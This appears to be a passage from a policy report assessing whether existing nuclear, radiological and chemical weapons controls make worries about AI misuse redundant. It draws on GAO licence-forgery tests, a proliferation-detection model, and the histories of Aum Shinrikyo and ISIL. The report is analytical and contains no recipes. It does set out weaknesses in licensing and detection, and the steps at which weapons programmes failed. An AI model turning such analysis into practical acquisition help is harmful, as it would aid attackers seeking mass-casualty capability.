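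They also tell a story from Senator Joseph Biden, who had asked the three American weapons laboratories whether terrorists with the nuclear material could make a bomb. The laboratories said yes, and some months later they built a device from legally available parts, leaving out the nuclear material, and brought it to a secure hearing room in the Senate. This goes further than the Livermore experiment, in which nobody built a device. But the builders worked at weapons laboratories, so their success is weak evidence of what a novice could do.

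### The objections

Critics have often argued that a small group could not build a nuclear bomb, because Iraq's government spent years and billions of dollars without producing one. Bunn and Wier reply that Iraq spent the money on making fissile material, which a group with stolen material would not have to do. They add that a terrorist device, unlike a military weapon, would not have to be safe, reliable or small enough for a missile or an aircraft. This seems a good answer to the example of Iraq, although it doesn't show that building a bomb from stolen material would be easy.

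Other critics doubt that terrorist groups could build a bomb. Many of al-Qaeda's recruits had little technical training, small cells might not be able to sustain a long project, and the group lost its sanctuary in Afghanistan in 2001. Bunn and Wier accept that these problems make success less likely, but they answer that the technical team could be small, that a group might still recruit specialists, and that there were still other places where governments had little control.

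*Nuclear Terrorism*, a review essay on two books that took the danger very seriously, calls the threat of a group building a bomb from scratch "greatly exaggerated" but warns against dismissing it. According to Kwok, John Mueller finds that terrorist groups have shown limited desire for nuclear weapons and have made even less progress towards them. The Cato Institute says that predictions of nuclear spread have been too gloomy for decades. In 1958, for example, the National Planning Association expected a rapid rise in the number of nuclear powers by the mid-1960s. Those forecasts concerned governments, which have different reasons for wanting a bomb, but their errors are a reason not to assume that people will build whatever they can design.

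### If the knowledge was already public

Able physicists already had the basic design knowledge by the mid-1960s, so AI cannot have created public access to it. But AI could reduce the skill needed to use it. With a model's help, a group with ordinary engineers might do what once took three exceptional physicists, or at least make fewer mistakes in trying.

How much this matters depends on who is right about the difficulty of building a device. Suppose that a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the material and, as Bunn and Wier's view might suggest, an even chance of making it explode once they have it. Their overall chance of setting off a device is then 1 in 2,000. Perfect technical help from AI would double that to 1 in 1,000.

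Now suppose the sceptics are right and a group with the material would succeed only once in a hundred tries. The combined chance is then 1 in 100,000. Perfect help with design and construction would raise it a hundredfold, to 1 in 1,000, which is again the chance of getting the material. These figures are invented, but whatever the real ones are, such help can never raise the chance of success above the chance of getting the material.

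So the easier someone thinks it is to build a bomb, the stronger their grounds for saying that AI adds little to this part of the danger. Either way, the redundancy claim holds only if terrorists have a very small chance of getting the material and AI does not raise that chance.

### Could AI help someone get the material?

A group that cannot make fissile material would have to steal or buy it. The argument against calling concerns about AI misuse redundant is that AI could help with the theft, even if it adds nothing to the weapon's design. Much less has been published on this than on AI and biological weapons.

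*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) addresses this question most directly. The authors' research centre, VCDNP, and the Frontier Model Forum brought together AI developers and nuclear security specialists, who had rarely spoken to each other, for two online meetings in July and October 2025. They also consulted other experts separately. The discussions covered the theft of Category I material, the class that requires the strictest protection, and sabotage that would release dangerous amounts of radiation.

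Case Lackner and Kara divide an attack into three phases: choosing a target, planning the attack and acquiring the skills for it, and carrying it out. The participants generally agreed that AI would help mainly in the first two. Their chief concern was that a model can quickly gather and interpret large amounts of public information. A great deal of information about civilian nuclear sites is public, but much of it is too long and technical for most people to use without help.

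They expected AI to make existing kinds of attack quicker to prepare and more likely to succeed, but not to create entirely new ones. At the best-protected sites, an attacker with a good plan would probably still have to get past the guards and barriers, though the plan might improve the odds.

Some participants doubted how new even this help was, since software could already sift large amounts of data before the latest AI models. Case Lackner and Kara leave the question open and note that future models may bring new risks. Their evidence is expert judgement from discussions that an AI industry body paid for, and they did not measure any uplift. Their report does identify a way AI could raise the chance of getting fissile material, which help with bomb design cannot do.

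Their recommendations mostly concern nuclear security. They want AI developers to stop models from reconstructing sensitive information about nuclear sites, but they expect the regulators and operators who protect those sites to do most of the work, partly because a malicious user can easily disable an open-weight model's protections. They also say that security staff cannot rely on a fixed checklist while models keep changing, and that states may need to reconsider how much information about nuclear facilities they publish.

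This is close to the wrong-remedy position. But Case Lackner and Kara ask for physical protection to change because of AI, so they are not saying that today's controls are already enough.

### Radioactive sources and the dirty bomb

Controls on fissile material would not prevent a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to spread radioactive material. It causes no nuclear explosion and needs no uranium or plutonium. Hospitals, builders and laboratories use suitable radioactive sources every day for purposes such as treating cancer and sterilising instruments.

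The international system sorts these sources into five categories by the harm they could do to someone who handles them without shielding. A category 1 source could kill within an hour. A category 3 source could cause permanent injury after several hours, but is unlikely to kill even over days. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the states that share its licensing work oversee about 80,000 category 1 and 2 quantities, according to the NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026). Additional security rules apply to those two categories but not to category 3.

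A dirty bomb would do far less damage than a nuclear bomb. Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007), in *Nuclear Security*, told the US Senate that a dirty bomb's main purpose would be terror and disruption, and that evacuation and cleanup would probably have serious economic costs. Physics Today's *Government sting acquires dirty bomb materials* (2022) reports a later official warning of hundreds of deaths and billions of dollars in damage.

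Kutz and colleagues worked for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO has tested the licensing of radioactive sources several times by posing as a buyer:

- **2007:** Investigators obtained a genuine NRC licence for a company that existed only on paper. They altered it, and two suppliers agreed to ship machines containing a category 3 quantity in total. The investigators did not buy them. They withdrew a second application, to a state regulator, when an official said she would visit the premises.
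- **2016:** GAO tried three times to get a licence for another fake company and succeeded once. It then altered the licence and placed orders that could have brought it twice the permitted quantity, as White (2016), an NRC health physicist, acknowledged on the agency's blog.
- **2022:** GAO reported that it had used forged licences to buy category 3 material from two American companies. It refused the deliveries, so the material went back to the sellers. The NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* adds that a further order failed because the licence was recognised as a fraud.

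After the first test, the NRC quickly suspended the licensing programme concerned, and it issued new screening guidance within days of the suspension. One of its commissioners said he had begun to require face-to-face meetings with applicants (PBS, 2007). After the 2022 test, the NRC reminded licence holders of their duty to check buyers' licences and kept working on a stricter rule. That rule would have required sellers to verify category 3 licences through the NRC's system or with the authority that issued them.

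The rule never took effect. In March 2024 the Commission announced that it was "unable to reach a decision", and it formally dropped the work the next month, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024). The status page for GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) lists both recommendations as still open in March 2026. The second was to make licences harder to forge, and the NRC expects to finish testing new security features for them in 2027.

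In April 2026 the NRC also proposed relaxing some of the rules for category 1 and 2 sources. Among other changes, licence holders would no longer have to reinvestigate staff with access every ten years, and would have to give security refresher training every three years instead of every year. The NRC argues that the remaining rules would still protect the material, and that no ten-year reinvestigation has ever led to someone losing access. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

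GAO's tests exposed a gap that existed before today's AI models and that people can exploit without AI. The view that AI adds no capability may therefore be roughly right about dirty bombs, although AI could make such deception easier for more people. But the claim that existing controls make concerns about AI misuse redundant also requires those controls to work, and here they failed in tests over fifteen years. Checking a licence with the authority that issued it would address the weakness more directly than restricting a model's answers about radiation.

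### What is established for non-state actors

No terrorist group has set off a nuclear explosive. Bunn and Wier describe al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as the most capable and best-funded groups to have tried to get one, and find no sign that either had assembled what it needed. The CIA still judged in November 2001 that there was a real possibility of al-Qaeda developing a crude device.

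Terrorists cannot realistically make their own fissile material, and an AI model that only explains bomb design does not change this. Whether a group with stolen material could build a working bomb is still disputed. It is unknown how much AI would help a group steal the material, because nobody has published a measurement of this. For now, existing controls make concerns about AI teaching bomb design redundant, provided that the guards and barriers around existing stocks can also stop attackers who use AI to plan.

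## Could AI help a state make fissile material without being detected?

Terrorists who want a nuclear weapon have to steal or buy fissile material, but a state can make its own, and guarding existing stocks doesn't prevent that. The main obstacles for a state that wants a bomb are the difficulty of the work and the risk that other governments will discover it too early. AI could in principle reduce both, so the claim that existing controls make concerns about AI misuse redundant is harder to defend for states than for terrorists.

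Inspectors and intelligence agencies look mainly for the production of fissile material. Allison and Herzog explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) that enrichment and reprocessing need large plants or give off detectable emissions, while a state can later assemble a weapon in small laboratories. A state that could hide its production would therefore get past the stage at which others are most likely to notice.

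### Iraq before 1991

The Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) treated Iraq as a test of whether a country can make up for a lack of skill with money. Their study, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, 1996), traces the Iraqi programme back to the mid-1970s. The government gave it high priority and plenty of money. Its staff searched the open literature thoroughly, obtained computer programs relevant to weapons, and bought specialised equipment from companies in at least seven countries. Interceptions stopped only some of the orders.

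In 1981 Israel bombed the French-supplied reactor that Iraq may have intended to use to obtain plutonium. That left Iraq with uranium enrichment, which experts generally consider harder.

IAEA safeguards largely missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors were checking the sites Iraq had declared, while the secret work went on elsewhere with equipment bought abroad. They learned the programme's extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. This failure led to the Additional Protocol.

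After about fifteen years, Iraq had not produced enough material for a single bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that its greatest weakness was a shortage of skilled people, which held back both enrichment and weapon design. The enrichment work never reached the necessary scale. Iraq produced at least five bomb designs, and an American weapons designer who assessed them thought them all primitive, though each was better than the one before. Experts still disagreed about how close Iraq had come to building a bomb.

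Iraq hid a large programme from inspectors without AI, but it could not make the programme work. If AI could have supplied the missing skill, the outcome might have been much worse.

### Libya's purchases

Libya tried to buy more of what it needed ready-made from A. Q. Khan's black market, which sold centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and the documents for making them. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery picks this network as a case where the spread of technology should have been especially likely to succeed.

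In his account, the goods were poor. Khan had stolen the plans from the European enrichment company Urenco, which had already abandoned that design. The plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and they left out the designers' reasons for choosing particular materials or dimensions. Some of the parts customers received were used or broken. Khan himself later said the Libyans and Iranians had lacked the infrastructure, trained staff and know-how for the job.

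Libya was also slow to start making parts at home, and Montgomery suspects that its leaders may have wanted the programme partly as a bargaining chip. American and British intelligence knew of the shipments by 2000. By 2003 they had penetrated the network deeply enough to track a consignment from the factory to a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, before it was intercepted. Montgomery describes the programme they ended as practically nonexistent.

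Iraq and Libya both got stuck at producing fissile material, and neither made enough for a bomb. Equipment limited Iraq partly and Libya more seriously, because Libya had bought bad machines. But better machines would still have needed people who could install, run and repair them, and both countries had too few.

North Korea had more success with technology from the same network. It chose a better Pakistani design and was probably making the parts itself by 2009, though Khan contributed little to its first nuclear test, in 2006, which used plutonium. Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge, according to an estimate that Montgomery cites, while countries that developed a simpler machine of their own took two years on average. Montgomery concludes that outside help can slow a programme down. But Pakistan still got the bomb, and North Korea's experience suggests that the same help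 is more useful to a country that already has capable engineers.

### Which skills could AI replace?

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that nuclear weapons depend on tacit knowledge. They interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories and compared the histories of several national programmes. The first plan for the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos provided for 43 people, but less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. Much of the physics had been known from the start, but the engineering took far more work than the physicists had expected.

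Later programmes still took years, even with better instructions. The physicist and spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of an American bomb, but Soviet scientists still needed four years to copy it. Britain needed five, even though more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. American officials believed that China had given Pakistan a proven design, and that Pakistani engineers then spent several years learning to build the part that sets off the explosion.

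MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that nearly all these programmes were producing their own fissile material at the same time, so their length does not show how long the weapon alone would have taken. Some also had less money or labour than the Americans. They also acknowledge that the laboratory staff may have had a motive to stress experience, since many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing and argued that computers could not replace tests, and that a country can gain some of the necessary experience in civilian nuclear power.

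The study is mostly about making weapons, but Iraq's trouble with enrichment suggests that tacit knowledge also matters for producing fissile material. The study's relevance to AI depends on whether software can take over such knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that engineers can turn some tacit skills into written procedures or build them into machines. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article on their research, describes American design programs of up to a million lines that ran on the most powerful supercomputers of the time. The people who used these programs were emphatic that human judgement was still needed.

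A list of what a country needs for a bomb appears in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. Besides the will to build one, Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, names:

- enriched uranium or plutonium
- physicists, chemists and specialists in materials and electronics
- computing power
- processing plants
- money
- institutions able to run a very large construction project
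- a place to build and test the device

AI might reduce the number of specialists a country needs and make those it has more productive. It could search the technical literature, though Iraq managed that well without it, and run or check calculations, though older software already handled many of these. Coaching might help more. If an engineer could describe a fault and get a sound diagnosis, a programme might recover quickly from mistakes that would once have delayed it for months. A country in Libya's position might at least have learned sooner that its plans were incomplete.

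But a model can only diagnose what people measure and report to it. It cannot mine uranium, supply electricity, give a machinist steady hands, or make a badly run ministry pay for spare parts on time.

Allison and Herzog think that large language models may help with the design of enrichment and reprocessing plants, and that a state might combine this help with 3D printing to make parts that export controls would otherwise keep it from buying. They acknowledge that current models often have narrow expertise and can be less reliable than human researchers. Montgomery replies that 3D printing itself requires a good deal of skill. Some of the special powders it uses are already under export control, and an order for them can alert intelligence agencies, much as an order for centrifuge tubes once did.

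### A model of hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of the contest between states that hide nuclear work and those who try to find it. They offer it as a way to think through the consequences of different assumptions, not as a forecast.

The model uses two unitless scores, P for the ability of would-be proliferators to avoid detection and D for the world's ability to detect them. In 2025, P starts at 20 and D at 50, because most experts believe that detectors are well ahead. The important quantity is the gap, P minus D, which starts at −30.

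The gap determines the chance that others detect a secret attempt. In the authors' equation 5, with their standard values filled in, that chance is:

detection probability = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × (P − D)))

The 0.10 is the minimum probability of detection. Even if concealment is very good, one attempt in ten is still discovered, perhaps through an informer or a chance tip. Equation 2, earlier in the paper, has the opposite sign, which would make detection more likely as proliferators gained an advantage, but the published results fit equation 5.

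| Gap (P − D) | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| −30 (2025) | almost 100% |
| −10 | 98% |
| −5 | 89% |
| 0 | 55% |
| +5 | 21% |
| +10 | 12% |

The chance of detection therefore falls sharply as detectors lose their lead. Detection is nearly certain when they are ten points ahead and mostly fails when they are ten points behind.

P grows quickly at first and levels off as it approaches a cap of 120:

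P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here t is the number of years since 2025, and g sets the speed of growth. D rises in steps because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis, as they did after the discoveries in Iraq. In the standard version, D rises to 55 in year three and 59 in year seven.

Finally, the paper assumes that states begin secret weapons work at a rate of 0.05 attempts per year, or one every twenty years. This figure comes from giving each of about ten technically advanced states a 0.5 per cent chance per year. As a check, the paper counts two secret programmes that began and came to light after 1991, which gives about 0.06 per year, though this count leaves out any programmes that were never discovered.

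The expected number of undetected attempts over ten years is then the attempt rate multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, added up over the decade:

R(10) = ∫₀¹⁰ 0.05 × (1 − detection probability) dt

In the slow-AI case, language models level off at about the ability of a good graduate student, and concealment capability (P) doubles roughly every three years, a growth rate (g) of 0.23. P reaches 55 after about 6.3 years and overtakes detection capability (D). The detector upgrade in year seven comes slightly too late because P has reached 60 by then, so detectors remain behind for the last 3.7 years of the decade.

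When P is well ahead, 90 per cent of attempts escape detection. At 0.05 attempts per year, that gives 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 undetected attempts per year, or 0.17 over 3.7 years, which matches the published figure. The chance of at least one undetected attempt in the decade is therefore about 16 per cent.

In the two faster cases, P doubles about every 25 months or every seven months. Detectors lose their lead after about 4.4 years in the first and 1.1 years in the second, and the expected number of undetected attempts rises to 0.26 and 0.40, respectively. A full recalculation of all three cases with equation 5 gives 0.16, 0.25 and 0.40, close to the published numbers. If the rate of attempts is constant, the total cannot exceed 0.45, even if detection stopped working on the first day.

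In the model, heavy investment in detection raises D by 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six, to a final value of 82, and each point of advantage counts for more. In the slow case this almost eliminates the risk, because P reaches only 80 by the end of the decade. In the middle case it delays the crossover until year seven. In the fastest case it delays the crossover by only about four months, and the expected number hardly changes.

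They then consider the possibility that more governments might try to make fissile material secretly once hiding it looks easy. In this scenario, the rate of attempts rises to as much as four times its normal level after P moves far ahead of D. This increase has its largest effect in the fastest case.

| Growth of P | P overtakes D | Standard detection | Heavy investment | More states try | More states try, with heavy investment |
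|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: doubles about every 3 years | 6.3 years | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Faster: every 25 months | 4.4 years | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Fastest: every 7 months | 1.1 years | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

The last four columns give the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years. Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection can contain the danger if AI improves at a moderate pace. If it improves very fast, they expect export controls, restrictions on model weights, and reducing governments' reasons for wanting a bomb to help more. In that case, existing controls would not make concerns about states misusing AI redundant, because even much stronger inspections would leave a risk that measures aimed at AI could reduce.

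### What if AI cannot hide a plant?

This conclusion depends heavily on the cap of 120. D never rises above 59 in the standard version or 82 with heavy investment, so the model's assumptions guarantee that AI will eventually defeat detection, and faster growth only makes that happen sooner.

The paper justifies a cap on the grounds that physics and the handling of material limit what even an excellent design tool can achieve, but it doesn't show why the cap should be twice as high as the best standard detection. It tests other caps only between 100 and 140, and finds that the choice matters much less than how readily states would try. This is to be expected, because detectors lose anyway within that range.

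Lower caps give very different results. In the fastest case, with standard detection and a constant rate of attempts, a cap of 45 reduces the expected number of undetected attempts from 0.40 to about 0.006. A cap of 50 reduces it to about 0.03, and a cap of 60 to about 0.28. The expected number therefore rises roughly ninefold between caps of 50 and 60. Because the scores have no unit, nobody can measure which of these values is closer to the truth.

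The cap also determines whether investing in detection is worthwhile. With a cap of 60, heavy investment would cut the expected number in the fastest case from 0.28 to less than 0.001. The finding that detection cannot keep up with very fast AI therefore depends partly on the choice of cap.

The main disagreement is about how many of a secret plant's traces AI could remove. A plant needs a site, power, uranium, equipment and staff, and it gives off heat. Montgomery notes that a building full of 3D-printed centrifuges would release as much heat as one full of ordinary centrifuges. Heat probably led analysts to Kangson, a suspected secret enrichment plant in North Korea. AI might reduce the number of staff or suspicious purchases, but a working plant would still use energy and material.

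This doesn't prove that the cap is low, because traces reveal a programme only if somebody searches in the right place and recognises what they find. Iraq's programme left traces too, but inspectors missed most of it because they were looking elsewhere.

The growth rates are another weak point. The slowest is based on the spread of technologies such as 3D printing, the middle one on the pace of progress in computer chips and language models, and the fastest on a trend in AI abilities. Even if a model's test results double in seven months, a state's ability to conceal a plant may not grow as quickly.

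The starting point is also uncertain. The paper sets the slope of its detection curve to match the IAEA's target of about 90 per cent, but when the detectors lead by 30 points (a gap of −30), its equation gives almost 100 per cent. The equation gives 90 per cent only when that lead has shrunk to about five points. The IAEA's target is also for detecting the loss of declared material, which is a different task from finding an undeclared plant.

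The model gives each attempt a single chance of detection, though a real programme lasts for years. If a programme took five years and faced the minimum 10 per cent chance of detection each year, its chance of staying hidden throughout would be 59 per cent, instead of 90 per cent. According to one passage in the paper, raising this minimum from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fastest cases, but under equation 5 the reduction is only about 6 per cent.

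The model also counts undetected attempts whether or not they produce a bomb, so a hidden programme as ineffective as Libya's would count the same as one that succeeded. It therefore leaves out the difficulty of making a programme work, which mattered most in both Iraq and Libya.

### Can governments make use of the help?

Montgomery thinks emerging technologies will have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. A country has to get access to a technology, then use it widely, then fit it into a complicated programme. It can fail at each stage through lack of skill, poor management or weak motivation. If it succeeds, other countries usually respond with tighter export controls, better monitoring or sabotage.

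By one count, there were at least fourteen transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002, and most helped the recipients less than one might expect. The governments that most want outside help are often the least able to use it. The designs shared by the Khan network also helped intelligence agencies learn which parts to watch for.

Allison and Herzog answer that AI is different from the hardware in these cases. Ordinary businesses already use general-purpose models, so most countries will have people who know how to work with them. AI can also help pass on tacit knowledge, which plans never did. They compare this with Ukraine, whose drone-racing hobbyists became the core of its military drone operations.

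The comparison is only partly convincing. Ukrainian hobbyists already knew how to fly drones, a skill the army needed, but using a chatbot at work does not teach people to run an enrichment plant. Countries with a civilian nuclear industry have a better starting point, and AI would probably help them more than it would have helped Libya.

But if Iraq and Libya, Montgomery's own examples, were held back by a lack of skill, then a technology that supplies skill is more worrying than another set of stolen plans. His argument is persuasive about obstacles that AI does little to remove, such as bad government, weak motivation and missing industry, but less so about technical inexperience, where the past may be a poor guide if future models can coach people well.

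He does identify a gap in Allison and Herzog's model, in which D rises by the same amount in the same years whether P rises slowly or quickly overtakes it. In reality, governments would probably react to evidence that a country had used AI to hide a plant, as they reacted to Iraq and to the Khan network. The reaction might come too late to stop that country, but it would make the next attempt harder.

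### AI on the inspectors' side

Those trying to detect secret nuclear programmes also use AI. According to Allison and Herzog, the IAEA is applying machine learning to remote monitoring and inspections, and software can flag anomalies in images and video. Intelligence agencies look for patterns in trade, shipping and financial records that suggest illicit purchases. The organisation preparing to monitor the nuclear test ban uses machine learning to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. Researchers have also had some early success using AI with thermal satellite images, but automatic detection is difficult when states deliberately disguise their nuclear sites.

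These tools have had failures too. Montgomery describes a trial in which machine learning searched news articles for signs of nuclear weapons work and missed known cases. He expects developers will have to design systems for this task instead of adapting general ones. He also warns that people may distrust a result when nobody can explain how the software reached it. That distrust would matter if the IAEA had to persuade its Board of Governors that a member state was cheating.

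A more practical use is to have software flag anomalies for human analysts to check. That could help inspectors decide where to look, which they got wrong in Iraq. It would not get them into a building that a government keeps closed, as the IAEA's present dispute with Iran over access shows.

Inspectors may also be slow to adopt tools that work. Allison and Herzog report that promising software can sit unused for years while officials deal with validation rules, commercial secrecy and objections about sovereignty. They propose a joint programme of governments, inspection bodies and technology companies that would offer prizes and grants for new detection tools. In their model, when AI is improving fast, introducing an upgrade two years earlier reduces the risk more than making the upgrade twice as large. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore*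 calls AI-driven monitoring promising, but criticises the treaty's members for again neglecting such uses at their preparatory meeting in 2025.

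## What has limited terrorists' use of chemical weapons: controlled materials or missing skill?

The best argument that existing controls make concerns about AI misuse redundant is that fissile material is hard to get. That argument does not apply to chemical weapons, which need nothing as scarce as plutonium, yet chemical terrorism has been rare. If controls on materials are the reason, they should keep working however much chemistry an AI model can explain. But if would-be attackers mostly lacked skill, AI could increase the risk considerably.

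Most of the evidence comes from two groups. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The Islamic State, or ISIL, used chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria while it held territory there.

### Aum Shinrikyo's money, chemists and failures

Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) give the fullest account of the cult's weapons work in *Aum Shinrikyo*. Between 2008 and 2012 they interviewed several former members, including the cult's chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, and its leader's doctor, Tomomasa Nakagawa, both imprisoned in Tokyo. Prison rules limited each interview to an hour and forbade recording. The researchers warn that memories were patchy and some of what they heard was probably wrong.

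Shoko Asahara started Aum in 1984 as a yoga school. By the end of 1989 it had about 4,000 followers, 390 of whom had given up their families and property to live in its communes. In August that year, the Tokyo authorities recognised it as a religious corporation, which brought tax advantages and some legal protection from the state. Members had already killed a follower who wanted to leave. In November they murdered a lawyer who was investigating the cult, along with his wife and baby son. They left an Aum badge at the scene, but the police hardly pursued the group.

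Asahara and his candidates stood for parliament in 1990, spent about $7 million and won no seats. He then turned to weapons that could kill large numbers of people. His biological programme failed at every attempt. The chemical programme began in earnest in June 1993, when Hideo Murai, one of the leaders, asked Tsuchiya to study chemical weapons, supposedly for the cult's defence. Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry. He read up on the subject in a university library, ordered equipment openly, and had made a few grams of sarin about a month after setting up his laboratory.

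Murai then ordered 70 tonnes. The cult built a chemical plant near Mount Fuji, where about 100 followers eventually worked, and the United Nations later put the cost of the building and its contents at $30 million. The leaders declared the plant complete in September 1993, but it never produced sarin. Nakagawa blamed the men in charge, who had never run anything so large and tried to scale up the laboratory method without adapting it. All the sarin Aum used came from laboratory work, which had yielded about three kilograms by the end of 1993.

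The cult also had trouble releasing it. Late that year, cult members twice tried to kill the head of a rival religious organisation. The first attempt had no effect. For the second, Murai had a follower convert a truck in about a week. The follower warned him that it would catch fire, but Murai overruled him. The truck caught fire during the attack, and the driver nearly died of poisoning.

In June 1994, cult members drove a better truck to Matsumoto to kill judges who were about to rule on a case involving the cult. A light wind carried the gas into neighbouring flats and houses. Eight people died and about 200 were injured. The police suspected one of the victims because he kept weedkiller at home.

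Newspapers reported in January 1995 that investigators had found traces of sarin near the cult's plant. Aum then destroyed its stocks and disguised the building. In March its leaders learned that the police would raid them on the 22nd, so they had a new batch made within two days and released it on the subway on the 20th. This batch was about half as pure as the sarin used at Matsumoto, and the attackers punctured only eight of their eleven bags.

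Thirteen people died. The official count of 6,252 injured consists mainly of people who claimed compensation, and Danzig and colleagues think perhaps a few hundred had serious physical injuries, some of which lasted for years. They believe purer sarin, or a better way of spreading it, would have killed many more people.

### Law, skill or secrecy?

Controls on materials hardly hindered Aum. The cult bought its chemicals commercially through companies it had set up. Japan had no law against making poison gas, so the police could not charge anyone for that even after the soil samples pointed to sarin. They eventually planned the raid because a fingerprint linked a member to a kidnapping.

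Aum bought its chemicals before most of the present controls existed. The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, and the Australia Group's lists do not cover sales within a country. Aum's success is therefore poor evidence that a similar group could buy the same chemicals today. Of the Convention's 193 members, 131 have laws covering all the basic prohibitions and duties that the OPCW expects them to enact, 36 have laws covering some of them, and 26 have either passed no such law or not reported one (OPCW, 2026). Danzig and colleagues think that a plant as large as Aum's would probably attract police attention now, but that a group could still hide small-scale production.

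Police work did limit the damage, though it came late. The cult feared a raid, so it destroyed its purer sarin, stopped production for two months and then rushed its last batch. The same fear also prompted the subway attack. Danzig and colleagues conclude that police pressure can badly disrupt a weapons programme even when it does not deter the people running it.

Sources disagree about how much skill the chemistry itself required. Danzig and colleagues argue that a chemist of ordinary ability can make a chemical weapon from the published literature, while a biologist needs far more tacit knowledge to grow an unfamiliar microbe. At the launch of their report's first edition, Danzig said that "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe" (quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, by contrast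 call Aum's expertise unusual and say that making kilograms of nerve agent would ordinarily take a state's backing.

The quantity probably explains much of this difference. Tsuchiya needed about a month to make a few grams and several more months to accumulate three kilograms, and the factory never worked. Above all, the cult lacked the engineering skill to run a plant and to release the product.

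Aum could not easily recruit people with that skill, because it had to keep the work secret. It couldn't advertise for specialists as a company would, so it gave each job to whichever trusted insider seemed closest to qualified. As a result, a virologist ran a programme based on bacteria. Second opinions were also hard to get. Rank depended heavily on religious standing and fundraising, so Tsuchiya, the most capable scientist, had little authority. His superiors had him making illegal drugs, explosives and other poisons alongside the sarin.

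Nakagawa, who had inside knowledge, thought the cult would have achieved mass production within a few more years. Nobody can check his prediction, but Danzig and colleagues find that Aum kept correcting its mistakes, for example by replacing the truck that burned with one that worked. Aum's lack of skill slowed it down, which gave the police time to act.

### The Islamic State

The Islamic State controlled the territory where it worked, so it did not have to hide from the local police. When it captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014, it took over the university. UNITAD, the UN team that investigated the Islamic State's crimes in Iraq, found that the group deliberately misappropriated the university's funds.

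The Islamic State also had some experience to draw on. *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts* traces the group's efforts back to the network of Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who died in 2006. That network had planned to attack the Jordanian intelligence headquarters in Amman with truck bombs and up to 20 tons of industrial chemicals, hoping to spread a toxic cloud over the city. The Islamic State had at least one experienced specialist too, Abu Malik, an engineer who had worked in Saddam Hussein's chemical weapons programme. In January 2015 the US military announced that an air strike had killed him.

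UN investigators found evidence of ISIL's chemical weapons programme on the group's electronic devices. According to the Arms Control Association, ISIL tested poisons on prisoners, some of whom died, and repeatedly used chemical weapons against civilians in Iraq between 2014 and 2016. The inquiry began with an attack on the town of Taza Khurmatu in March 2016, according to UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use*. Yönt's *UN Investigative Team Presents Report on ISIL Activities in Iraq* reports that the team had identified more than 3,000 victims of such attacks by the end of 2021.

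Other investigators have confirmed attacks in Syria. OPCW (2024) found reasonable grounds to believe that ISIL units used sulfur mustard, a blistering agent from the First World War, while trying to capture the town of Marea on 1 September 2015. A joint inquiry by the United Nations and the OPCW held the group responsible for using the same agent at Umm Hawsh in 2016, according to SCM's *Both ISIL and Syrian Government responsible for use of chemical weapons* (2017). The Arms Control Association's *Islamic State Group Blamed for Chemical Attack in Syria* cites the Syrian Network for Human Rights, which has documented five attacks by the group in Syria with 132 casualties.

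These figures are hard to compare with Aum's because the injuries of the 3,000 victims in Iraq varied widely in severity, and the attacks took place over years of war. Still, the known results are modest for a group that ruled whole cities. It relied on an agent that armies had used a century earlier, in attacks that accompanied ordinary fighting.

Investigators set out to establish who was responsible, so their findings are weaker evidence of why the group did not get further. The group may have lacked engineers, lost them to air strikes, or found bullets and explosives more useful. Export controls and customs officers outside its territory may also have hindered it. But the programme remained limited even though no government was enforcing the Convention or Resolution 1540 inside that territory, so legal controls were probably not the only obstacle.

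A group could avoid most of the technical work by taking finished weapons from a state. The OPCW describes this as an acute risk in Syria, where the new authorities are trying to account for the chemical weapons of the government that fell in December 2024. In January 2026, OPCW inspectors went to a site near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might have counted as chemical weapons, but the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials, who have opened an investigation, said that someone had removed them in December and that a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. An AI model would add little to this danger, and guarding and destroying old weapons would reduce it directly.

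### What could an AI adviser have changed?

A knowledgeable AI model that answered Aum's questions would have helped with some of the cult's problems much more than with others.

| Aum's obstacle | Kind | What good technical advice might have done |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to make a small amount | Skill | Saved Tsuchiya a few weeks at most; helped a group without a chemist more |
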